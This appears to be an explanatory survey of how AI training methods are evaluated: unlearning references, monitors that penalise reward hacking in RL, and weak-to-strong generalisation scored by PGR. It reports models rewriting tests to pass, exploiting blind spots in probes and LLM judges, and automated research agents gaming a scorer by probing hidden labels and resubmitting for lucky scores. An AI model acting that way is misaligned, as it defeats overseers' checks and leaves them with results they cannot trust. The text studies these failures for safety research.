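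Triantafillou and colleagues propose separate names for the two tasks. "Untraining" removes the influence of listed examples, and its reference is a model retrained without them. "Unlearning" removes a behaviour or concept, and its reference is a model that never trained on any example of it. They class deletion requests as untraining, and the partly identified corruption that Goel and colleagues studied as unlearning. A common privacy test measures how well an observer can guess whether particular examples were in the training data. If the guesses fail on the forget set, that is good evidence of untraining, but the model may still have learned the behaviour from examples that nobody listed.

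Even for deletion, some methods may be unable to match a retrained model. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) examines methods that use only gradients from the forget set, applied to models trained in stages, as language models often are. When models went through the same stages in different orders, the loss of accuracy on GSM8K maths problems after unlearning differed by more than 20% between orders. Because the effect of these methods depends on the model's training history, they cannot reliably reproduce the retrained model's behaviour.

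Recent work on faulty data still uses a retrained model as the reference. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) uses the examples that a filter flags as mislabelled as the forget set, and a model retrained without them as the ideal. If the filter misses some bad labels, the ideal model learns from them. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026) removes people with unreliable data from a system that estimates how engaged someone is, and also uses retraining to check whether removing them helps at all. If a developer had identified 400 of 500 poisoned images, the same check could show that the trigger still worked after retraining, provided the developer tested the model on images with the white patch.

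## Penalising reward hacking with a monitor that is always right

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a high reward. The reward is usually an imperfect measure of what the developer wants, so the model may find a way to earn it without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a program might disable the tests that would show that it failed.

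One remedy for reward hacking is to run a monitor during training and withhold the reward from any answer it flags as a hack. Researchers can test this with a monitor that is always right, because they built the loophole and can check whether the model used it. A real developer has to rely on a monitor that makes mistakes, and the model may learn to exploit those mistakes.

### A coding task with a loophole

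Wong, Engels and Nanda studied this problem in *Steering RL Training* (2025) and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medium and hard programming problems. The model earned 3.0 points for a program that passed the tests and 0.5 for properly formed code.

The loophole in the 2025 study was that the model's code could replace the tests with its own. An answer counted as a reward hack if it passed the replacement tests but failed the real ones. Nobody told the model about the loophole, and before training the model tried to use it in only 0.09% of answers. It discovered the loophole after 80 to 100 training steps. By the end of training, it hacked on 79% of its attempts at new problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway.

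The researchers also trained the model with the loophole closed, which shows how well it can learn to program when it cannot cheat. A successful remedy should keep hacking near zero and produce a model that programs at least as well as this reference model.

### Two interventions and four kinds of monitor

Wong and colleagues used a monitor's verdicts in two ways. A penalty subtracts 3.0 points from a flagged answer, which cancels the reward for passing the tests. Screening discards the flagged answer. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares 16 answers to the same problem and makes the model more likely to produce those that score above average. A penalised hack stays in this comparison and so trains the model not to hack, but the model learns nothing from a screened hack.

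They used four kinds of monitor:

- The ground-truth monitor checks each answer against the real tests, so it is always right.
- The flipped-label monitor takes the ground-truth verdicts and reverses a random share of them. Reversing 10% simulates a monitor with 90% accuracy.
- The activation probe reads the internal activations of the model in training.
- The judge is another language model that reads each answer and decides whether it is a hack.

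Only the probe and the judge could work in deployment. A developer who could run the real tests on every answer would reward the model for passing those tests, and the loophole would disappear.

A developer also cannot work out the ground truth from the training records alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves this by constructing two opposite accounts of which rewarded answers were correct, both consistent with the same records. A monitor with access only to those records must give the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

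### Three runs with a perfect monitor

In the 2025 study, Wong and colleagues trained three models with different random seeds for each combination of monitor and intervention. With the ground-truth monitor, hacking fell from 79% to about 0% under the penalty and to 0.9% under screening. Both groups of models also solved more problems than the loophole-free reference. The researchers had not expected this and did not establish the cause, but they raised the possibility that the reference models might have picked up a similar bad habit that nobody noticed.

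A realistic monitor seemed to do as well as one that is always right. When the researchers used a probe with 80% accuracy to apply the penalty, none of the three models learned to hack. With a flipped-label monitor at 90% accuracy, the average hacking rate was 15%. The probe appeared to work better despite its lower accuracy, and the researchers suggested that it might be detecting early signs of hacking.

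The difference could easily be due to chance, which would be a simpler explanation. The 15% average came from three runs, and hacking occurred in only one of them, compared with none of the three runs in the other condition.

The two accuracy figures also measure different things. Accuracy is the share of all answers that the monitor classified correctly during training. Each run produced about 51,000 answers, and the runs with the probe penalty contained at most three hacks each. An accuracy of 80% therefore means the probe wrongly flagged about a fifth of the honest answers. It barely reflects the share of hacks the probe would have missed, whereas the flipped-label monitor was bound to miss about one in ten.

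The probe was more realistic than an oracle, but it also had information that a developer facing an unknown hack would lack. The researchers trained it on hacks of the same kind, written for other problems in the same dataset by models that had already learned to cheat. It reached an AUROC of 99%. A developer could build such a probe only after letting a model learn the hack and recognising it.

The judge in this study, Claude Haiku 4.5, had no such training. It caught 85–95% of the hacks but wrongly flagged so many honest answers that its accuracy during training was only about 50%. Penalties based on its verdicts still gave some protection, but two of the three models hacked under screening. Under both methods, the models learned much less about programming.

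### Ten runs with realistic monitors

The 2026 study was a harder test. Wong and colleagues used ten seeds, trained for 400 steps instead of 200, and built a probe from examples of other misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. The probe classified 76% of coding answers correctly before training began. A new judge, Qwen3 235B, received a general description of reward hacking that did not mention the loophole, and was right 86% of the time.

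Most runs still hacked when either monitor applied the penalty. Models trained against the judge ended up only slightly better at programming than before training, and far below the loophole-free reference. Those trained against the probe ended up slightly worse than before training.

The researchers compared these monitors with flipped-label monitors at 70% and 90% accuracy. Both flipped-label monitors matched or beat the realistic ones at preventing hacking and at preserving what the model learned. This is unsurprising for the 90% monitor, which was more accurate than the probe and the judge, but the 70% monitor made more mistakes than either.

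Wong and colleagues found that the models learned to exploit mistakes in both realistic monitors. The judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the first three runs against it. On the same answers, accuracy fell by 30% to 34% for three other judges that weren't used in training. The judges evidently share some weaknesses, so replacing one with another may not restore much accuracy.

The contrast with the 2025 probe may not be due to its training examples alone, because the 2026 study also used longer runs and a different type of probe. But an experiment with only the perfect monitor would clearly overstate the benefit of penalties because, as with self-correction, the baseline (here, unmonitored training) makes no use of the oracle.

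### How accurate does a monitor need to be?

Wong and colleagues explain the flipped-label results by comparing the average reward for hacking with the average reward for an honest attempt. A successful hack earns 3.0 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for properly formed code. If the monitor has accuracy q, it flags the hack with probability q and takes away 3.0 points:

reward for hacking = 3.5 − 3q

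At the time when hacking takes hold, about 35% of honest attempts succeed. An honest attempt therefore earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 = 1.55 points on average, before any penalties. The monitor wrongly flags a share 1 − q of these attempts:

reward for trying = 1.55 − 3(1 − q) = 3q − 1.45

In the paper, hacking earns 0.8 points and trying earns 1.25 when the monitor is 90% accurate. The paper describes the false alarms as falling on 10% of correct attempts, but trying earns 1.25 only if the monitor penalises 10% of all honest attempts. If false alarms fell only on correct attempts, trying would earn about 1.45.

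The two rewards are equal when 6q = 4.95, so the break-even accuracy is 82.5%. Below that, a model earns more by hacking than by trying. Wong and colleagues did not report this threshold, which is calculated from the paper's figures.

If the model honestly solves a share s of the problems, the monitor's break-even accuracy is 1 − s/2. A model that solves 49% needs a monitor with 75.5% accuracy, and one that solves 20% needs 90%. On a problem that the model never solves honestly, no accuracy below 100% is enough.

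Such problems matter because GRPO compares answers to the same problem. In the 2025 study, this helped hacking take hold in the run with the 90% monitor. Hacks earned 0.8 points on average, while wrong answers earned only 0.5, for properly formed code, so training favoured the hacks. The researchers calculated that raising the penalty to 4.0 would have lowered the average hack's score to −0.1, but honest answers flagged by mistake would also have lost more.

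Real monitors seldom make both kinds of mistake equally often. If a monitor flags a share r of hacks and a share f of honest answers, hacking earns 3.5 − 3r and trying earns 1.55 − 3f, so trying earns more reward only if r − f is greater than 0.65. The table applies this to the monitors in the 2026 study, using error rates measured before training. The rewards for the probe, the judge and the 70% monitor are again calculated from published figures.

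| Monitor | Accuracy | Hacks flagged | Honest answers flagged | Reward for hacking | Reward for trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 1.55 |
| Flipped labels, 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Judge | 86% | 67% | 4% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 10% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Flipped labels, 70% | 70% | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |

The probe missed about half of the hacks before the model had learned anything about it. Hacking got about 0.7 points more reward than trying to solve the task, almost the same margin as under the 70% monitor. The probe's higher accuracy came from raising few false alarms, which didn't make it a better deterrent. The model exploiting the probe's mistakes may therefore not be the only reason for its poor result.

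Before training, the judge left almost no average incentive to hack, whereas the 70% monitor left a large one. If only error rates mattered, the judge should have worked much better.

### Why random error is a second idealisation

The flipped-label monitor is meant to be a more realistic version of the perfect monitor. It makes mistakes, but they are random, so they have no pattern for the model to learn.

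Suppose a model can hack in ten ways, all equally common at first, and a monitor catches 90% of the hacks. If the monitor's misses are random, each way of hacking goes uncaught 10% of the time. The model cannot improve its chances by switching from one to another, and the monitor still catches 90% of the hacks at the end of training.

Now suppose the monitor always catches nine of the ten ways to hack and always misses the tenth. It also catches 90% of hacks at first. But the tenth way earns 3.5 points each time and the others earn 0.5, so training gradually replaces the others with the tenth, and the share of hacks that the monitor catches falls towards zero. Measuring error rates before training could not distinguish the two monitors.

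Researchers have compared random and structured errors more directly in the automatic checkers that mark a model's answers during training. A checker that accepts a wrong answer has much the same effect as a monitor that misses a hack, since in both cases the model is rewarded for something it should not be. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed mathematically how random checker errors affect training. In their analysis, the outcome depends on J, the share of right answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. The model still learns to answer correctly if J is above zero, only more slowly, but gets worse if J is below zero. Experiments with programming tasks showed the same switch from improvement to decline at zero.

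The monitor calculation uses the same difference, r − f, but there it must exceed 0.65 instead of zero. The threshold is higher because 65% of honest attempts fail and earn nothing for correctness, while a hack that the monitor misses always earns the full reward.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, then tested errors with a pattern. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, and added chosen faults to an otherwise perfect checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but made little difference to the final result. The same was true when the checker rejected right answers in a certain format, because the models learned to use a different one.

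Accepting wrong answers was more harmful. In some experiments, the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. With one word, accuracy stopped improving well below its normal level. With another, it fell almost to zero, because answers containing that word tended to use a worse method. The effect also depended on how common the word was at the start, since a model cannot be rewarded for something it never writes.

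In another experiment, the checker accepted answers close to the right one. When the researchers halved the accepted range, keeping only near misses on one side of the right answer, the checker made fewer mistakes but training went worse. The models seem to have learned from the one-sided range to guess too high or too low.

Random errors are not always harmless, however. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, concludes that the structure of a checker's errors generally matters more than their rate, but it also cites an experiment in which a Llama model collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped at random, while a Qwen model tolerated 40%. Some structured errors also do little damage. In one of the reviewed studies, faulty tests accepted many wrong programs without affecting the model's real accuracy, apparently because the model never learned to exploit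 them.

Even the way experimenters spread random errors can affect the result. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on programming problems and reversed 10% of the test results. The best score was 0.900 without errors, 0.891 when they reversed all the results for a problem together, and 0.854 when they reversed results individually. They state that neither pattern represents a checker with persistent blind spots. With a small language model as the checker, the best score was 0.704, but that checker differed in both its error rate and its error pattern.

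*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that a real checker's mistakes tend to occur together on answers to the same problem, perhaps partly because some problems are harder than others. Flipping each verdict independently does not reproduce this pattern.

A flipped-label monitor therefore shows how much random error a penalty can tolerate, but not whether a real monitor with the same accuracy would work. It will usually make the real monitor look better than it is. Similarly, a method of removing dangerous knowledge can look better than it is when it is tested with documents missed at random.

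### What the perfect monitor established

In the ground-truth experiments, a penalty stopped this kind of hacking without making the model worse at programming. The failures in 2026 must therefore come largely from the monitors rather than from penalising hacking itself.

The perfect monitor also showed that screening has a weakness better detection would not fix. In the 2026 study, four of the ten models still learned to hack when the researchers used ground-truth labels to screen out every hack. An answer counted as a hack only if it replaced the tests and failed the real ones, so correct answers that replaced the tests stayed in the training data, as did failed attempts to cheat. A model could therefore learn to replace the tests from answers that were correctly labelled as not being hacks.

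With an imperfect monitor, missed hacks could have explained this failure. The perfect monitor ruled that out and showed that screening needs a broader definition of the behaviour to remove. A monitor that also flags attempted hacks could work better, even though it would be less accurate on strictly defined hacks.

### Changes that helped realistic monitors

Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. When Wong and colleagues used a problem set of which the model could already solve 49% rather than 20%, the share of runs in which it hacked fell from 100% to 60%. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training made almost no difference, so the easier problems did not merely delay hacking. This fits the reward calculation, in which a model that succeeds more often gains less from cheating.

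Lowering a monitor's threshold so that it flagged more answers also helped, as did a larger penalty. When the researchers halved the penalty to 1.5 points, it failed to prevent hacking, probably because even a perfect monitor would leave a hack with 2.0 points, compared with 1.55 for an honest attempt. But with a double-weight penalty that rose with the monitor's score, 40% of runs degenerated, and the model gave useless answers that the monitor did not flag.

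GLM 5.1, the more capable judge, was harder to exploit than Qwen3 235B. Models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. The judges' accuracy before training did not predict this difference, as it was 85% for GLM 5.1 and 86% for Qwen3 235B.

For probes, the researchers recommend screening instead of penalties. Under a penalty, the model's internal activations changed in ways that made the probe less reliable. Screening prevented this, although some models still hacked. A probe trained on examples of the same hack suppressed it well, but stayed fully reliable only when the researchers repeated the runs that had supplied the examples, which would cost too much in most large training projects.

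Egashira and colleagues tested a different remedy that used the perfect checker only some of the time. Using it in one step in ten largely rescued the runs that had stopped improving too early, but preventing a collapse required using it in half the steps. A developer might approximate this with occasional expert checks, if experts can recognise the fault.

Wong and colleagues combined several of their changes in two other tasks. In one, a model answering medical questions could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. The improved probe and judge each reduced this behaviour by more than 22 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the other, a model writing short biographies could earn more by inventing details. The improved judge cut the hacking rate by 86 points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. That probe had caught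 68% of the hacks in its test examples, but only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

Even these monitors were partly idealised, because the researchers chose the probes' thresholds for both tasks using labelled examples of the hack in question. A developer facing an unknown hack would not have such examples. The researchers suggest that a developer could instead set the threshold by counting false alarms in the first 15 to 20 training steps. That would work only if hacking had not yet begun, but in the medical task the model was already agreeing with some wrong suggestions before training.

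## Weak-to-strong training scored against a ceiling of correct labels

The monitors in the coding experiments made mistakes that a small model learned to exploit. Human supervisors make mistakes too, and will probably make more as AI systems take on work that people can't check. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, people may not be able to tell whether all of it is safe to run. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI proposed studying this problem in advance by having a weak model supervise a stronger one.

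"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and scored them by performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels that the method closes. Future supervisors will not have correct labels, so this idealised ceiling makes weak supervision look worse than a comparison with deployable alternatives would. But researchers can inflate PGR by training the ceiling model poorly or by using the correct labels to search for a method.

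### A weak teacher and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained three models for each experiment:

1. The teacher is a small model trained on part of a dataset with correct labels. Its test score is the floor. It then labels the rest of the data, making some mistakes.
2. The student is a much larger model trained on the teacher's labels.
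3. The ceiling model is another copy of the large model, trained on correct labels.

PGR divides the student's improvement over the floor by the gap between the floor and the ceiling, so a student that copies its teacher, mistakes included, scores 0. Burns and colleagues hoped students would score higher because a large model may already be able to do the task from its earlier training. In that case, the labels only need to indicate which task to do, and even flawed labels might be enough.

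The researchers tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles and on the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, which predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Students nearly always outperformed their teachers. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median PGR on the language datasets was about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when they added a "confidence loss", which encourages the student to keep its own predictions when they differ from the teacher's. On the reward-model data, ordinary training usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

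### How the floor and ceiling affect the score

Suppose the floor is 60 and the student scores 70. If a better training recipe raises the ceiling from 80 to 90, the PGR falls from 0.50 to 0.33. Researchers who put little effort into training the ceiling model will therefore report a higher PGR.

The ceiling also makes it hard to compare students with each other. In a test on ImageNet photographs, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to teach two newer models. The table gives accuracy in percent.

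| Student | Floor | Student's score | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 42% |

The second student was 3.5 points more accurate, but its PGR was lower because there was a larger gap between its weak supervisor and its ceiling. Ranking the students by PGR would therefore put the first ahead, even though a developer who wanted the most accurate classifier would choose the second.

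Noise is also a problem when the floor and ceiling are close together, because an error of e points in the student's score changes the PGR by e / (ceiling − floor). If the floor is 70 and the ceiling is 72, one point of noise moves the PGR by 0.5, so a student whose true PGR is 0.5 could easily appear to have recovered none or all of the gap. Overestimating the ceiling by e points lowers the PGR by about PGR × e / (ceiling − floor), and overestimating the floor by the same amount lowers it by about (1 − PGR) × e / (ceiling − floor).

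*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) raises this concern about its own test of 500 maths problems. One teacher scored 11.4% and the ceiling was 19.6%, a gap of 8.2 points. For a student scoring about 15%, the standard error is 1.6 points, or about 0.19 on the PGR scale. The researchers found consistent results on a set about ten times as large, which cuts the standard error to about 0.05 on that scale.

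### When the teacher beats the ceiling

The ceiling is the score of a model trained on correct labels, and other models can exceed it. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, asked the teacher each question in several forms and trained the student only on the questions that the teacher answered most consistently. In one set of tests, Mistral-7B taught Llama 3 8B, a model of similar size from another company. The teacher scored higher than the ceiling on two of the four datasets.

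The table gives accuracy in percent. HellaSwag tests common sense, ETHICS tests moral judgement and GSM8K tests school maths. Guo and Yang marked PGR as invalid for HellaSwag and ETHICS. The PGR values in those rows are what the formula would give.

| Test | Teacher | Ordinary student | Filtered student | Ceiling | PGR, ordinary | PGR, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 89.4 | 86.6 | 90.0 | 89.1 | +9.3 | −2.0 |
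| ETHICS | 89.4 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 86.5 | +7.8 | +1.2 |
| GSM8K | 11.6 | 9.2 | 10.5 | 12.6 | −2.4 | −1.1 |

When the ceiling scores below the teacher, as it did on HellaSwag, the denominator of PGR is negative and a worse student gets a higher PGR. The filtered student outperformed both the teacher and the ceiling but has a PGR of −2.0, while the ordinary student did worse than both and has a PGR of +9.3.

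The GSM8K scores are formally valid but almost as hard to interpret, because the gap is only one percentage point, or about 13 of the test's 1,319 questions. Another of Guo and Yang's methods, which gives more weight to answers that the teacher repeats, scored 12.4% and had a PGR of +0.85. A range of 3.2 percentage points in accuracy therefore became a range of 3.3 in PGR, on a scale meant to run from 0 to 1.

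Students can also exceed the ceiling on familiar data but fall well short of it on other data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested reward models on human preferences from several sources. With the best method, students averaged 0.11 points above the ceiling when the test data came from the same source as the training data. On other sources, they scored 5.45 points below a model trained on correct labels from the source being tested.

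The student scored 5.45 points below this second ceiling, which has two advantages over it, correct labels and labels from the right source. To separate the two, the researchers also trained a model on correct labels from the student's own source. That model scored 5.22 points below the ceiling, so weak supervision accounted for only about 0.23 points of the student's gap. Attributing the whole gap to the teacher's mistakes would greatly underrate the method.

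### Correct labels used during development

Researchers can let correct labels influence weak-to-strong training indirectly, as with other methods meant to work without labels. Burns and colleagues report that they checked students against the correct labels many times while developing their methods. To limit the effect, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of this process.

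Burns and colleagues also measured how much it could help to use correct labels to decide when to stop training. When the teacher is much weaker than the student, the student often improves at first and then gets worse as it learns the teacher's mistakes. Stopping when the student did best on correct labels raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the reward-model data. On the language datasets, it raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with stopping when the student best matched the teacher's labels. They call this use of correct labels "cheating" and say it isn't a valid method, but they use it to show that learning the teacher's mistakes is a real problem and that a better stopping rule could be worth finding.

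Early stopping of this kind would distort a comparison between methods because they don't benefit equally. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, early stopping added about 15 points to ordinary training but only about 5 to training with the confidence loss, which already discourages the student from copying mistakes. The measured advantage of the confidence loss would therefore shrink by about 10 points if both methods used early stopping, and grow by about 5 if only the confidence loss did.

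In another experiment, Burns and colleagues first trained the student on the text of the ChatGPT conversations, without the human preferences, which made it a better reward model. This extra training also improved models that then learned from correct labels, so they gave the ceiling model the same training. Keeping the old ceiling would have exaggerated the gain. With the new ceiling, PGR still rose by 10 to 20 points.

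### Why a weak model may be too easy a teacher

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic about human supervision, partly because today's large models are not very good at imitating the mistakes of smaller ones, whereas future models may be very good at predicting what people will say. To test an extreme case, they included the teacher's answer in every question, so that the student could easily copy it. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

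Another experiment used artificial teachers that were equally accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. When the mistakes were random, students could learn to ignore them and became much more accurate than their labels. When the mistakes were easy to predict, such as always mislabelling the longest questions, students quickly learned to copy them. A test with randomly flipped labels would therefore overstate how well weak-to-strong training works, just as it overstates how well a monitor works during reinforcement learning.

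The other reason is that the large models' pretraining data probably included human discussions of similar tasks. This may make knowledge of these tasks easier to bring out than knowledge no human has written down. The ImageNet experiment avoids this problem because the DINO models were pretrained only on unlabelled images, and it still produced PGRs of 42% and 58%.

### Alternatives that PGR leaves out

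A positive PGR shows that the student outperformed its teacher, but a developer could also use the strong model without training it on the teacher's labels. On chess puzzles, training on labels from very weak teachers made some students perform worse than the same model without that training. Comparing the students only with their teachers could not reveal this.

Another option is to train the strong model on the correct labels that the teacher learned from. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, compare the two approaches with the outperforming ratio (OPR):

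OPR = error of the strong model trained on the few correct labels / error of the student

If the OPR is below 1, the developer would do better to skip the teacher and train the strong model directly, which also takes less computation.

Dong and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which each model uses a limited number of the data's features, and noise in the teacher's training labels causes most of the error. The student inherits the teacher's errors in the features they share and averages out most of the others. The table applies their formulas to a teacher with 200 features and a student with 100, given 401 labelled and 4,000 unlabelled examples. Errors are shown relative to the teacher's, and the ceiling model has correct labels for all 4,401 examples.

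| Shared features | Teacher | Student | Strong model, 401 labels | Ceiling | PGR | OPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 4.5 |

In the first row, the student recovers more than half of the gap, but direct training on the 401 labels would have given a lower error. In the second row, the student is much better than either deployable alternative. Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where direct training eventually outperformed weak-to-strong training as the number of correct labels grew, even when the models shared few features.

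The OPR suits a developer who has some correct labels today, and it follows the rule that a baseline should be able to use every label the method used. It is less informative about the problem that motivated the research, in which a human expert supervises a more capable model. In that case, the teacher's training data corresponds to the expert's education, which the developer can't provide as a labelled dataset.

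### Automated researchers and a PGR of 0.97

PGR is a convenient target for automated research because it gives each method a single score that a computer can calculate. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on raising PGR. Each agent could propose ideas, write code, train models and share its findings with the others. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred.

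Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and the best PGR they reached was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000.

The agents never received the correct labels directly. They sent predictions for the test questions to a separate program, which held the labels and returned a PGR. They could do this as often as they liked, so the test data influenced which ideas they kept. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had essentially become a validation set.

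Some agents exploited this access, while others found shortcuts in the data:

- They trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next one.
- They changed the prediction for one test question and submitted again. If the PGR rose, the new answer was right, and if it fell, the old one was. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about.
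- On a maths task, they noticed that the most common answer to each problem was often correct.
- On a coding task, they worked out which programs came from the same language model, and which models' programs were more often correct. They also wrote and ran tests on the programs, which made both the teacher and the student unnecessary.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped misuse of the scorer only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, states that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that used such tricks. The researchers had chosen the chat task for the main search partly because it was harder to exploit than maths or coding.

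Even after cheats are disqualified, an honest agent can still benefit from the labels by trying hundreds of ideas and keeping the one that scores best against them. Part of its lead will then be luck, as with any choice among many settings.

### Testing the ideas on new tasks

The researchers then applied two of the best ideas to maths and coding, allowing changes only to the methods' settings. According to Anthropic, the best idea achieved a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, where it scored about double the best human-tuned method. The second achieved 0.75 on maths but did worse than the teacher on coding. Wen and colleagues say it failed on coding because it relied on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker for code.

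These results are better evidence than the original 0.97 because the agents had not developed the ideas on those tasks. A harder test within the same task would not have been enough, because some of the shortcuts in maths and coding also worked on the harder problems that the researchers had held out to check whether methods generalised.

A further test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system. The idea they tried had scored 0.78 on the original chat task, so it was not the one that scored 0.97, although Anthropic's summary describes it as the most effective. It works in four steps:

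1. Ask the strong model, before any training, which of two responses is better, using several wordings and both orders.
2. Use its answers, and how consistent they are, to estimate how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong.
3. Combine the teacher's label with the strong model's preference to get a probability for each possible answer, and train the student on these probabilities.
4. Use the student's predictions to improve the estimates, then train again.

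On Anthropic's data, the best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues explain that the strong model's preferences in the first step were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to elicit the model's knowledge because they only asked it to choose A or B in a single word. Letting it reason first might have worked better, but they had not tried that. They also observe that the agents tend to exploit features specific to the data and models they work with.

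One failed attempt with one idea doesn't show that the others would fail. Nor does it test the method that scored 0.97.

### What the 0.97 establishes

The score shows that, for one pair of models and one dataset, a student trained without correct labels can do almost as well as one trained with them. It also shows that AI agents can find such a method quickly when they get a reliable score for each attempt. Because the idea succeeded on maths, luck or leaked labels are unlikely to explain most of the result.

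The result does not show that the agents could have found the method without the scorer. People who supervise a more capable model on work they cannot check would have no correct labels to build a scorer from. They would have to develop the method on tasks with known answers and hope it transfers. The weaker results on coding and Claude Sonnet 4 suggest that it may not.

The score also depends on how the ceiling model was trained. One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, combined the predictions of 16 students. Combining 16 models trained on correct labels would probably raise the ceiling too. If the ceiling was a single model, part of that method's PGR came from combining models rather than from making better use of weak labels.

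The comparison between the researchers' 0.23 and the AI agents' 0.97 is uneven. The two researchers spent a week tuning four existing methods, while the agents spent 800 hours and could invent new ones. A fairer comparison would give both sides the same number of scored attempts and test each side's best method once on new data.

### Ten safety problems and a perfect score

A later study by some of the same researchers used a different ceiling. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on one problem at a time for up to 48 hours. They measured progress on each benchmark by the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

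gap closed = (score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score)

A perfect score is a practical ceiling because it requires no model training, contains no noise and can't be exceeded. However, it may be unreachable. If a tenth of a benchmark's answers are wrong, a model that starts at 0.50 and becomes flawless will score 0.90, closing only 80% of the gap to a perfect score. A perfect score therefore tends to make methods look worse than a ceiling set by a trained model would.

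The researchers also excluded any benchmark on which the untrained model already scored 0.9 or more, to avoid very small gaps. They combined the benchmarks for each problem using the geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, compared with 57% using the ordinary average.

The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. The floor was the untrained model, so these figures don't measure how much the new methods improved on existing remedies. On flattery, for example, 98% of the proposed methods built on one published technique. Comparing the winning method with a carefully tuned version of that technique would show how much the agents had added.

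### Safeguards in the second study

Chen and colleagues made the scorer harder to exploit than it had been in the first study. Agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, and never saw the test questions. Another model read their code before each run and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. The researchers then checked the results in three ways:

- They kept one benchmark for each problem hidden from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten problems.
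- They ran Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the conversation. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every case.
- They applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements remained.

For the second and third checks, they chose among the leading methods based on each method's score on the hidden benchmark. They explain that the hidden benchmark therefore served as a validation set for that choice, while Petri remained the untouched test. The results on larger models are slightly less independent because they include scores on the same hidden benchmark.

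A final check of the records of all 1,601 methods found cheating in 39. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and none became a reported result.

The check for damage to other abilities was weaker. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the study, reports that a method could lower a score by up to about 11 to 13 points and still pass. All ten winning methods made the models worse at following precise instructions, and five lowered that score by 9.5 to 12 points. The figures for the gap closed do not account for this loss.

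### Comparing the best of 150 attempts with human proposals

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method outperformed them on all seven. Chen and colleagues caution against comparing the two directly because the safety researchers could not see a score and improve their ideas. They add that the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards.

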